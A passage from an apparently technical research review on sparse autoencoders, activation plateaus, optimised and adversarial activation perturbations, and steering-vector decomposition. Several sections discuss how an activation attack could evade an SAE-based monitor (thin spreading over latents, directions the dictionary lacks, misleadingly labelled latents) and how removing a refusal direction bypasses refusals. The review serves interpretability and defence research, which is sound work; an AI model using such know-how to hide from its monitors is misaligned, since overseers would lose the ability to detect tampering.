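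When Fort limited the attack to a random fraction of the vector's entries, its reach fell by about the same fraction. So no particular entries were essential, but particular directions might have been, because even a random quarter of the entries overlaps with nearly every feature direction. The optimisation penalised only wrong predictions, so the perturbations could be of any length. Fort's result shows that direct attacks are powerful, but not which directions they depend on. To find that out, researchers have to limit the perturbations' length and compare directions.

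### Are an SAE's errors unusually harmful?

One such comparison started a dispute about SAEs. In early 2024, the researcher Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 Small's residual-stream activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the originals. Gurnee measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed using *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Either the SAEs were systematically losing something important to the model's predictions, or random points were too weak a comparison.

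*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested the second possibility with better controls. It compared pushes of equal length in five kinds of direction. Two use real activations, and two use synthetic activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

| Control | Direction of the push | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
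| Isotropic random | Any direction, all equally likely | Ignores that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others |
| Synthetic difference | From the original activation to a synthetic one | Also subtracts the original activation |
| Real difference | From the original activation to another real one | Also subtracts the original activation |
| Synthetic mixture | From one synthetic activation to another | Ignores any clustering of real activations |
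| Real mixture | From one real activation to another, neither of them the original | Includes features with negative strengths |

An isotropic push spends most of its length on directions in which ordinary text hardly moves the activations, so a weak response from later layers is no surprise. The two difference controls fix this but introduce another problem. A push from $x$ towards $y$ also removes part of $x$, and removing something from an activation tends to disturb a model more than adding to it. Earlier work had found that switching off a latent had a much larger effect than doubling it. The mixture controls avoid both problems. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two of them is

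$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big(f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\big)\, w_i ,$$

a combination of real feature directions that has nothing to do with the activation being pushed.

Difference pushes affected GPT-2's output more than mixture pushes, and synthetic mixtures affected it more than isotropic pushes. Real and synthetic mixtures had almost the same effect. Most of the apparent excess effect of SAE errors disappeared with mixtures as the control. SAE errors and mixtures had nearly equal effects at layer 6, but the gap varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Their results are averages over about two million tokens in one small model.

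Even the comparison with mixtures may make SAE errors look slightly worse than they are. Replacing $x$ with its reconstruction subtracts the error $e(x)$, which is part of the original activation, so it is a partial removal. By Lee and Heimersheim's reasoning, removals do more damage. A fair control might therefore lie somewhere between a mixture and a difference, which would make the errors look even more ordinary.

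If pushing along an SAE's error changes the output about as much as pushing along a typical difference between two natural activations, an attacker can use the error direction with little loss of effect. Lee and Heimersheim also tested *end-to-end* SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Pushing along these SAEs' errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. So an SAE's errors can barely change the output at their usual size but change it a lot when someone pushes further in the same directions.

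### Activation plateaus

The flat start of that curve is common. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in an *Interim research report* on GPT-2 Small, rotated activations towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a move of 68% of the activation's length, and then changed quickly. This flat region is called an *activation plateau*. They found no plateau when they started from synthetic activations.

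Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because interference would accumulate from layer to layer unless the network removed it. A network that did this by treating small readings as zero would also ignore small pushes. They also expected pushes towards another real activation to leave the plateau sooner than pushes towards a synthetic one, and at first this seemed true. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in this second result, because both kinds of push subtracted the original activation.

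In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks. They moved gradually between the activations of two prompts that differed only in the last token. Each further layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper, though some pairs of prompts showed no plateau. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant changed little. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reported that the flat regions are much larger than the pieces on which an MLP is exactly linear and, unlike those pieces, seem to follow differences in meaning.

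Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found similar structure in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They describe *basins*, regions in which the model's layers draw nearby activations closer together, with barriers between them that push activations apart. Real activations lie in separate basins, while synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance generally share one. Real activations also usually grow in length from layer to layer, whereas synthetic ones often shrink. At the best layer of each model, ranking activations by this growth placed a real one above a synthetic one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time. So models process even a control that matches the mean and covariance differently from real activations, although GPT-2's average output differed little between the two kinds of mixture.

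After passing through more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow like real ones, which could affect where a monitor should look. An SAE at the layer of a push may receive an activation unlike any in its training data, while one several layers later may receive something close to normal. For example, Finlayson and colleagues moved only the first token of a response into the basin that Llama 3 8B Instruct uses when it refuses a request. The model then refused a harmless question, and the activations of later tokens fell into the refusal basin without further pushes. An SAE reading those later tokens might show ordinary refusal latents and no sign of tampering, but they didn't test this with SAEs.

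### Building activations from latents

If SAE latents were independent building blocks, any typical number of them at typical strengths should add up to a realistic activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this "bag of latents" idea in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. In the simpler of their two main methods, they replaced each latent active on a real activation with another that fires about equally often, at the same strength. The more careful method also preserved each latent's similarity in direction to the strongest latent.

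They first used these constructions as targets. They took a real activation at layer 1, moved it towards each target, and recorded the distance at which the final layer changed fastest.

| Target of the push | Average length at the steepest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Structured sum of latents | 21.7 |
| Simple sum of latents | 24.8 |
| Synthetic activation with matched mean and covariance | 26.2 |

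The structured sums came close to matching real activations, but partly because they lay nearer to the starting point. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of the distance to the target, the steepest change came 52% of the way to a real activation, 56% of the way to a structured sum and 57% of the way to a simple one, so the structured sums had almost no advantage over the simple ones. All these pushes subtract the original activation, as the difference controls do, so the subtraction can't easily explain the differences between them.

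They then started from the constructions and pushed towards random activations. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The plateaus around structured sums were about as weak as those around synthetic activations made without latents, and those around simple sums were weaker still. SAE reconstruction error contributed very little to this gap.

A dictionary can express these sums exactly with a normal number of latents, but the model doesn't respond to them as it does to normal activations. A monitor that checked only reconstruction error and L0 might accept them. To detect them, it would need information about which latents usually occur together, and matching their directions to the strongest latent wasn't enough to capture that. The experiment covers one layer of GPT-2 Small, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

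### Directions found by optimisation

The directions considered so far come from data, from an SAE or from chance. An attacker would optimise instead. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a method, known as MELBO after the title's initials, that optimises without choosing a target behaviour. It looks for a vector $\theta$ of fixed length $R$ that changes a later layer as much as possible when added to an earlier one. In its simplest form, the problem is

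$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = R}\; \sum_{i,t} \big\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0) \big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $Z_{i,t}$ is the later layer's activation for prompt $i$ at token $t$. The search can settle on different directions depending on where it starts.

For most prompts that Mack and Turner tried, an optimised vector made the model write fluent text with clearly different content when its length was between too short to have an effect and long enough to produce gibberish. Random vectors of the same length mostly changed nothing or led the model to rephrase its usual answer. Mack and Turner infer that the optimised vectors point largely along directions that are structurally important to the model. They suggest that a dictionary might lack those directions because an SAE learns to reconstruct its training data, which does little to make it represent features that matter only on unusual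 inputs. MELBO selects vectors for their impact, so it does not have this bias.

Optimised vectors work well for steering. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* reports that MELBO and a related method that needs less compute steered a model more strongly than contrastive vectors, which come from the difference between two sets of prompts. The related method uses the directions in which very small pushes at one layer have the greatest effect at another.

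A direction can change the model's output without being a feature. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) started from a MELBO vector and found hundreds of others, all perpendicular to one another, that produced very similar behaviour. If each were a separate feature, the model would have hundreds of nearly interchangeable features for writing code. It seems more likely that many different pushes can lead to the same behaviour, perhaps because later layers move the resulting activations into the same region.

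### A test for privileged directions

Sensitivity alone can't distinguish these possibilities, because a direction may strongly affect the output without being one the model treats specially. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested whether a model responds more to a pure direction than to a mixture of two. If a network removes interference while keeping genuine features, which they call *feature-specific error correction*, a push concentrated on one feature should leave the plateau sooner than one divided between two.

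Their main experiments use layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B. They rotate an activation $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$ without changing its length:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\, \lVert a \rVert\, \frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp \rVert} ,$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ perpendicular to $a$. This *norm-matched* rotation ensures that a stronger response doesn't simply come from a longer activation. They then measure how far the second-to-last layer moves, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The *plateau-breaking angle* is the smallest rotation at which this response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses, so that either direction alone can reach it.

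Next, they make the two directions perpendicular and combine them as

$$d(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\; d_1 + \sin\varphi\; d_2 ,$$

so that $\varphi = 0$ gives the first direction, 90 degrees gives the second, and 45 degrees gives an even mixture. They model the response to a push $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \lvert f_i \cdot v \rvert^p\Big) ,$$

where the $f_i$ are privileged directions of length 1, each $w_i$ is a sensitivity and $F$ is some fixed function. (Here $f_i$ is a direction and $w_i$ a number, the reverse of the notation for features above.) The plateau breaks when the sum reaches a certain level. The breaking angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ of the pure directions fix the two sensitivities. For a mixture that breaks the plateau at angle $\alpha$, this leaves

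$$x^p + y^p = 1, \qquad x = \frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_1}\,\cos\varphi, \quad y = \frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_2}\,\sin\varphi .$$

This curve is a *superellipse*. At $p = 2$ it is a circle in these coordinates, which scale each direction by its own breaking angle. As $p$ rises, the curve bulges towards a square, because mixtures have to go further before they break the plateau. Suppose both pure directions break it at the same angle. An even mixture then needs a value of $\sin\alpha$ that is larger by a factor of

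$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p} .$$

The factor is 1 at $p = 2$, about 1.06 at $p = 2.42$, and approaches 1.41 as $p$ goes to infinity, where each direction has an independent threshold.

The value 2 is special because the sum is then a quadratic form, $v^\top A v$. In $d$ dimensions, such a form has at most $d$ perpendicular axes with nonzero sensitivity. A network that computes in superposition would need many more than $d$ feature directions to stand out from the mixtures between them, which a quadratic form can't produce. If every axis is equally sensitive, no direction stands out.

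### Optimised directions look somewhat like features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the exponent for six types of direction. The contrastive directions covered 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. Each *random-difference* direction is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations, so it resembles a contrastive direction except that no concept connects the pairs. PCA directions are those along which activations vary most. The last column of the table below shows the result of applying the formula for an even mixture to each mean exponent.

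| Direction type | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The three candidate types have higher exponents than the three controls. The random-difference directions inherit the uneven spread of real activations, so their result shows that this spread alone doesn't produce an exponent well above 2. The contrastive result also held in five other language models, at other layers, and with vector addition instead of rotation. Mean exponents across these variations ranged from 2.24 to 2.63.

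In another test, they gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, and the exponent fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. They did the same in a small artificial network whose true features were known. True feature directions had exponents of 3 to 3.4, but directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones had exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. The modest values in language models could therefore come from directions that match the true features imperfectly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the small network's exact numbers, because its two layers and binary features are very different from a language model's.

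The MELBO row is the most relevant to adversarial perturbations. MELBO directions are found by optimisation, yet on average they behave more like candidate features than like noise. If attacks generally exploited arbitrary gaps in the model, one might have expected the MELBO exponent to be near 2.

But that evidence is fairly weak. The interval for MELBO starts at 2.01 and overlaps all three control intervals. The method may also favour a high exponent by design. It searches for peaks of sensitivity, and sensitivity usually dips between two separate peaks. A mixture of two MELBO directions would therefore tend to be less effective than either one, whether or not the peaks are features. The SAE result covers only the 33 most active latents out of about 16,000 in one dictionary, and rare latents may behave differently.

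Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer two other explanations for their results. Plateaus might come from a general learned robustness, perhaps in the form of broad basins like those Finlayson and colleagues describe, rather than from error correction for individual features. Or real activations might lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, and the model might correct small deviations back to it without any feature having the same direction everywhere. Under the first explanation, the difference between candidate directions and controls would still show that the network treats some directions preferentially.

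They also warn that an exponent above 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest possible exponent and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 therefore doesn't establish that a MELBO direction is a feature, though a lower one is evidence against it.

### Can many small nudges still work?

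If models respond less to mixtures, attacks that add up many tiny changes should be harder. The interference and dense-mixture accounts both rely on perturbations that a network with error correction should suppress.

The suppression is small for two directions but could grow with more. Extending the formula to $n$ equally sensitive, perpendicular directions gives a factor of $n^{1/2 - 1/p}$. With a hundred directions, an even mixture would have to be about 1.5 times as long as a pure push at an exponent of 2.42, and 2.2 times as long at the toy model's exponent of 3. This is an extrapolation, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only pairs.

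Interference attacks, however, use overlapping directions rather than perpendicular ones. In the earlier example of a hundred nudges, the target's reading reached 0.5 while each of the others stayed near 0.1. With equal sensitivities, the response model gives the target 20% of the total response at $p = 2$, 33% at $p = 2.42$ and 56% at $p = 3$. A higher exponent therefore suppresses the nudges more than the large reading they create. These percentages are only illustrative, because the measurements excluded pairs with much overlap and removed any that remained in the other pairs.

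The effect of many small nudges depends on whether they add up before or after the network suppresses small readings. If a neuron sums them in a single step, as in the toy models, its activation function receives one large value and does not suppress it. If each nudge first passes through a layer that removes weak readings, little may be left to add up. Most of the evidence for interference attacks comes from toy networks and image classifiers, while these exponents come from language models, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Still, they make it risky to assume that an attack on a language model's activations will consist of thousands of tiny nudges.

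### Does the dictionary capture these directions?

Plateaus also limit how an attack can hide from an SAE. A very small push can stay below every latent's threshold, but it will probably also have little effect on the model's output. In GPT-2 Small, the steepest change came after pushes of about 21 to 26, compared with a typical activation length of 56. A push that long can still hide by spreading thinly over many latents without switching them on, but this is less efficient in a model that suppresses mixtures. It can also follow directions that the dictionary lacks or switch on latents with misleading labels, and these two options become relatively more attractive to an attacker as suppression gets stronger.

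The exponents can't distinguish a feature the SAE never learned from one it represents well, because both could have equally high exponents. Mack and Turner's argument gives some reason to expect MELBO to find features the SAE missed. The error share would help settle the question, but no published study appears to report it for optimised directions alongside matched controls. A useful comparison would include isotropic pushes, real mixtures and known latents. It would have to match them by effect as well as by length, because an optimised push can change the output at a length where a random one does nothing.

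The closest work, *Line of Sight* (2025), studies how few latents it takes to rebuild a given concept vector in a model that handles both images and text. Its method searches the decoder's directions for the best combination, so it tests what the dictionary could express, not what a monitor would see in the encoder's output.

*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) gives a more direct but narrower result. Researchers suppressed a behaviour through selected latents, then restored it with optimised perturbations. The part of the perturbation missing from the SAE's reconstruction was enough to restore the behaviour in 23 of 24 cases, while the part carried by other latents was enough in only 2. The missing part clearly mattered most for behaviour in these cases. But the researchers held the most relevant latents fixed, which strongly favoured perturbations that avoided them. The counts also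 measure how often each part changed the model's behaviour, not how much of the perturbation's squared length it contained.

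## Decomposing steering vectors: dictionaries used off-distribution

Steering vectors test a dictionary more easily than optimised perturbations do, because researchers know in advance which behaviour each vector should change. If an SAE describes a refusal vector correctly, latents related to refusal should be active. But SAEs are trained on activations, while a steering vector is a difference between activations. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed that, because of this mismatch, an SAE's description of a vector can be almost independent of the vector itself.

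### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The usual recipe is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA). Researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they show a behaviour. In Mayne and colleagues' main example, the behaviour is corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. One question tells the model that it will be less helpful to free users and asks whether it consents to the change. One prompt ends with the letter of the consenting answer, the other with the letter of the refusing answer. If $a(q, y_+)$ and $a(q, y_-)$ are the activations at that letter, the steering vector is the average difference over a set $Q$ of questions:

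$$v = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \big[a(q, y_+) - a(q, y_-)\big] .$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic of the question. Assigning the letters at random keeps $v$ from encoding a preference for "A" or "B". To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of $v$ at every token position during generation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an alternative, activation addition, which uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at only one position.

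A good decomposition could show what a vector contains besides the intended concept. For example, all the corrigibility questions concern changes to a language model, so the corrigibility vector may also carry general content about computing. This extra content can matter for safety. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) cites a case in which a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests.

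### The encoder's bias drowns out the vector

Mayne and colleagues computed corrigibility vectors for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Their dataset had 340 prompt pairs, of which they kept 50 for testing. Steering worked best at layer 14, so they passed that layer's vector through a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 173. For comparison, they also passed in a vector of zeros, which contains nothing to describe. These were the five strongest latents for each:

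| Rank | Corrigibility vector | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | latent 4888, at 95.04 | latent 4888, at 89.06 |
| 2 | latent 15603, at 36.34 | latent 15603, at 35.94 |
| 3 | latent 12695, at 22.64 | latent 7589, at 19.80 |
| 4 | latent 7589, at 18.89 | latent 15471, at 11.84 |
| 5 | latent 2350, at 11.35 | latent 2350, at 10.74 |

The encoder gives latent $j$ the score $w_j \cdot v + b_j$, where $w_j$ is its encoder direction and $b_j$ collects the constant terms. The steering vector has a much smaller norm than a real activation, so $w_j \cdot v$ is small and the score depends mostly on $b_j$. Latents 4888 and 15603 again ranked first and second in vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination.

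The list is still partly informative. A JumpReLU leaves scores above the threshold unchanged, so the steering vector's own contribution to latent 4888 is the difference between the two readings, about 6. Latent 12695 isn't in the top five for the zero vector, so its reading there is below 10.74, and the steering vector must contribute at least 11.9 to it, about twice what it contributes to latent 4888. This comparison requires both columns, not just the left-hand one.

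Stretching the vector to the length of a real activation doesn't solve the problem. Real activations contain *default components*, which are present whatever the prompt. The default is strongly negative along latent 4888's direction, and the encoder's positive bias cancels it, so the latent's score averages about zero on ordinary text. CAA subtracts the default, because both prompts contain it, but the encoder still adds the bias. Making the vector ten times as long would therefore give latent 4888 a score of about 149, with 60 from the vector and 89 from the bias. Adding the original vector to an ordinary activation would raise the latent's score by only 6, which might not activate it, since the SAE's thresholds range from 1.12 to 9.86.

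### Decreases that look like increases

A steering vector can also lower features, because any feature that is stronger on the negative prompts gets a negative coefficient in the difference. The SAE's activation function never outputs a negative number, so the SAE can't represent these decreases.

Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the latents that fired on either set of corrigibility prompts fired more strongly on the negative ones. Across the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents with the largest average difference had a negative sign. A share near half is unsurprising, since swapping the two sets of prompts would flip every sign, but it means an SAE applied to the vector cannot show roughly half of the important changes.

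Worse, a decrease in one latent can appear as an increase in another. Latent 14004 fires strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so the steering vector pushes against its direction, but the SAE assigns it an activation of zero. Latent 3517 rarely fires on either kind of prompt, yet the steering vector activates it because its direction is nearly opposite to that of latent 14004 (cosine similarity −0.82).

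Reconstruction error would do little to reveal this. Suppose each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, and ignore the biases. A push of length 1 opposite to latent 14004's direction then gives latent 3517 an activation of 0.82, which reconstructs 67% of the push's squared length. The decomposition therefore assigns most of the push to latent 3517, which hardly responds to the prompts themselves.

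Both descriptions of the vector may sometimes be right. The vector weakens latent 14004 when added to an activation where that latent is strong, but it might switch on latent 3517 when added to one where latent 14004 is absent. Mayne and colleagues therefore question whether a steering vector has any interpretation that holds for every activation. They leave open whether its effect on behaviour also differs between the two cases.

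### A faulty encoder or a missing direction?

Both failures come from the encoder. Its bias is suited to inputs that contain a default component, and its activation function excludes negative coefficients. The decoder might still contain exactly the directions needed. But a better search in place of the encoder can only combine directions that the dictionary has learned, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) notes.

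*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) describes a case where the dictionary itself was the problem. The researchers trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using chatbot conversations. They then tried to reconstruct the model's *refusal direction*, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. For each SAE, they picked the latents whose average activations differed most between the two kinds of instruction and fitted new coefficients, positive or negative. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to reconstruct the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

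The encoder still influenced which latents entered that comparison. A simpler check skips the encoder and compares the decoder directions with the refusal direction. The closest one in the chat SAE was much closer than any in the web-text SAE. Removing that one decoder direction from the model's activations bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The training text mattered more than the model, since an SAE trained on the base model with chat data also beat one trained on the chat model with web text. The study used one small model and a single SAE per dataset, so some of the gap could be chance.

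*Line of Sight* describes a case where the dictionary contained the latents needed to reconstruct steering vectors. The vectors changed a model's description of one kind of object into a description of another, for example from hay bales to a pizza. Signed sums of about 20 latents steered almost as well as the full vectors, and fewer than 100 latents were enough for a close geometric match. Random vectors were much harder to reconstruct. As expected, the latents with positive coefficients responded to images of the target class, and those with negative coefficients responded to images of the original class.

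### Ways around the encoder

One remedy is gradient pursuit, which bypasses the encoder, so the encoder's bias can't dominate a vector with a small norm. Engels and colleagues found that it helped little on ordinary activations, but the encoder was trained on that kind of input, so their result may not carry over to steering vectors.

Results for steering vectors vary by behaviour. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) rebuilt a refusal direction for the language model Phi-3 Mini from two latents, both related to refusal. Removing the rebuilt direction suppressed refusals better than removing the original. The researchers warn that this result may not be robust, because they extracted the direction from the weights of an edited model and tested on only 100 prompts. For sycophancy, a three-latent reconstruction was weaker than the original in Phi-3, and they found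 no sparse combination that worked in the Gemma models. Results for MELBO directions were also weak.

A search that allows negative coefficients must still either subtract latent 14004 or add latent 3517. If it selects by geometry alone, it picks whichever fits slightly better, even if only the other was active on the prompts.

Another option is to choose the coefficients by their effect on the model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) did this for *task vectors*, which are averages of activations from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small" for antonyms. Adding a task vector to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

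A task vector is an average of activations rather than a difference between them, so it should keep the default components, but the SAE still described it badly. In Gemma 1 2B, encoding the vector directly activated more than ten latents on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction was noticeably less effective than the original vector. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, which combines information that no single activation contains. Restoring the default components may therefore not be enough to make a vector a normal input for the SAE. Gradient pursuit also lost much of the task vector's effect when limited to a few latents.

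Their own method starts from the SAE's coefficients $\theta$ and adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the model's loss on the task when it is steered with the vector rebuilt from $\theta$, and the second favours using few latents. Across several models and SAEs, this method removed 50 to 80% of the active latents while preserving the effect. Many of the remaining latents were easy to interpret, such as one that fires on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym appears.

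The rebuilt vectors often did better than the originals, which shows that the method is weak as a way of describing them. Only the starting point of the fit ties $\theta$ to the original vector. If the method were applied to an attack, it could find a different attack made of familiar latents, and we would learn little about how the original one worked.

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two activations separately and subtracting afterwards. The decoder's bias cancels, which leaves

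$$a_+ - a_- = W_{\text{dec}}\big(z(a_+) - z(a_-)\big) + \big(e(a_+) - e(a_-)\big) .$$

Both inputs to the SAE are now ordinary activations, and the difference in each latent's activation can be positive or negative. In the example above, latent 14004 would correctly show a decrease and latent 3517 almost no change. However, the result now includes two reconstruction errors instead of one. For the Phi-3 refusal direction, this method and gradient pursuit gave the same top two latents, which makes that decomposition more credible than either method could alone.

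Hiramatsu and colleagues instead train a small SAE on the differences between activations. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and leave out the decoder's bias. The coefficients still can't be negative, but the SAE can learn a separate direction for a decrease. A vector for unsafe behaviour contained components related to refusal, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. This approach needs thousands of examples of the kind of difference it describes, so it suits known steering methods better than a new attack.

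### How much of the steering effect survives

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared ordinary CAA vectors with vectors built from SAE latents. For the simplest SAE version, they encoded positive and negative examples, kept the latents whose average activations differed most between the two sets, and added or subtracted those latents' directions. The table shows steering success rates in per cent.

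| Model | Task | No steering | CAA | SAE-built vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Conflicting knowledge | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Less toxic text | 62.8 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Conflicting knowledge | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Less toxic text | 62.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 |

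The SAE-built vector did better in five of the six comparisons, though sometimes with less fluent text. So a vector built from SAE latents can still steer when the SAE is applied only to real activations. But a vector that steers much better than the original isn't a faithful copy of it. Liu and colleagues weight each latent by its average activation on the side where it is stronger, rather than by the difference between the two sides, and they discard most latents. Success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell as they increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500.

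Steering effect is a poor measure of geometric accuracy in general. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors produced by three methods. Their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, so none could account for more than about 18% of another's squared length. Yet they acted through largely the same connections inside the model, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more. Setting 85 to 96% of a vector's entries to zero also preserved most of its effect. A decomposition could therefore miss most of a vector and still steer well.

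### Encoding a perturbation with and without its activation

Passing an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ through an SAE on its own repeats the mistake made with steering vectors. It treats $\delta$ as a change from an activation of zero, which a model doesn't produce in normal use. The comparison should start from the activation $x$ that the attack actually changed:

$$\delta = W_{\text{dec}}\big(z(x+\delta) - z(x)\big) + \big(e(x+\delta) - e(x)\big) .$$

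This equation is exact. The first part lists the latents whose activations rose or fell. The second is the change in reconstruction error, which the error share measures.

The three-latent dictionary from earlier shows that the starting point matters even without any bias. When the push $(-1.2, 0.9)$ is encoded alone, the second latent reads 1.38, the first reads zero, and 15% of the push's squared length is left as error. When the push is added to the activation $(1, 0)$, it switches the first latent off, raises the second only to 0.88, and leaves 3% of its squared length as error. Encoding the push alone would not reveal that it switches off the first latent, which might be the one set to trigger an alarm.

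*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses a similar idea to design steering vectors. The method estimates how a vector would change each latent's firing rate across a dataset of real activations. For a latent with encoder direction $w$ that fires with probability $p$, the estimated change from a small push $v$ is proportional to $p(1-p)\,w \cdot v$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for latents that almost never fire, so this kind of estimate could miss an attack strong enough to switch on a rare latent. Encoding $x + \delta$ directly would catch it.

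The comparison's result depends on $x$, so one activation isn't enough to characterise a perturbation that an attacker can reuse on many prompts. A long perturbation can also move $x + \delta$ far from the SAE's training data even though the default components are still present, so the comparison still needs control perturbations of the same length.

If the error share is high, a signed search over the decoder's directions can help show whether the fault lies in the encoder or the dictionary. A close fit with few latents would mean the dictionary has the directions and the encoder missed them. If the search does no better on $\delta$ than on random vectors, the dictionary probably lacks a direction, and a better encoder won't help. Neither result shows which part of the perturbation changes the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers can add the two parts of the equation to $x$ separately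 and run the rest of the model each time.

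## Attacked and corrupted inputs seen through dictionary features

Researchers need a clean and an altered version of the same input to see how an attack on it changes the latents. They have built such pairs for images and text, but they usually measure something coarser than the error share. Some check whether an attack still works when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and others count the active latents.

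### Image attacks that survive reconstruction

Replacing an attacked activation with its dictionary reconstruction removes the reconstruction error. If the attack depends on that error, the network should return to the right answer.

Stevinson and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To compare latents, they generated 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked images, in which no pixel value changed by more than 0.02. The SAEs came from *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, and each had 49,152 latents for 768-dimensional activations. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when an SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations at one layer.

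| Images | No SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| With random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

At layers 2, 5 and 8, the reconstructions kept nearly everything the classifier needed for clean images, but they also kept enough of the attack that 98 to 99% of attacked images stayed misclassified. Stevinson and colleagues infer that the SAEs may filter out some adversarial noise but pass on the changes that cause the misclassification. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, by contrast, the part missing from the reconstruction mattered most. However, those perturbations had to succeed while the most relevant latents were held fixed, whereas the CLIP attacks could use any latent.

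An SAE can preserve enough of an attack to fool the classifier without preserving most of it. Image attacks often continue optimizing after the label has changed, so they can be stronger than necessary. If an attack would still work at a third of its strength, an SAE could lose half of it and the classifier would still be wrong. These accuracies are therefore compatible with a fairly high error share.

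*Prisma* reports that vision SAEs have many more active latents than language SAEs, so they may also reconstruct more of a perturbation. In the earlier language-model example, the error share of small random pushes was at least 98.8%. With a hypothetical 400 active latents in CLIP's 768 dimensions, that minimum would be only 48%.

### Could the attack have gone around the SAE?

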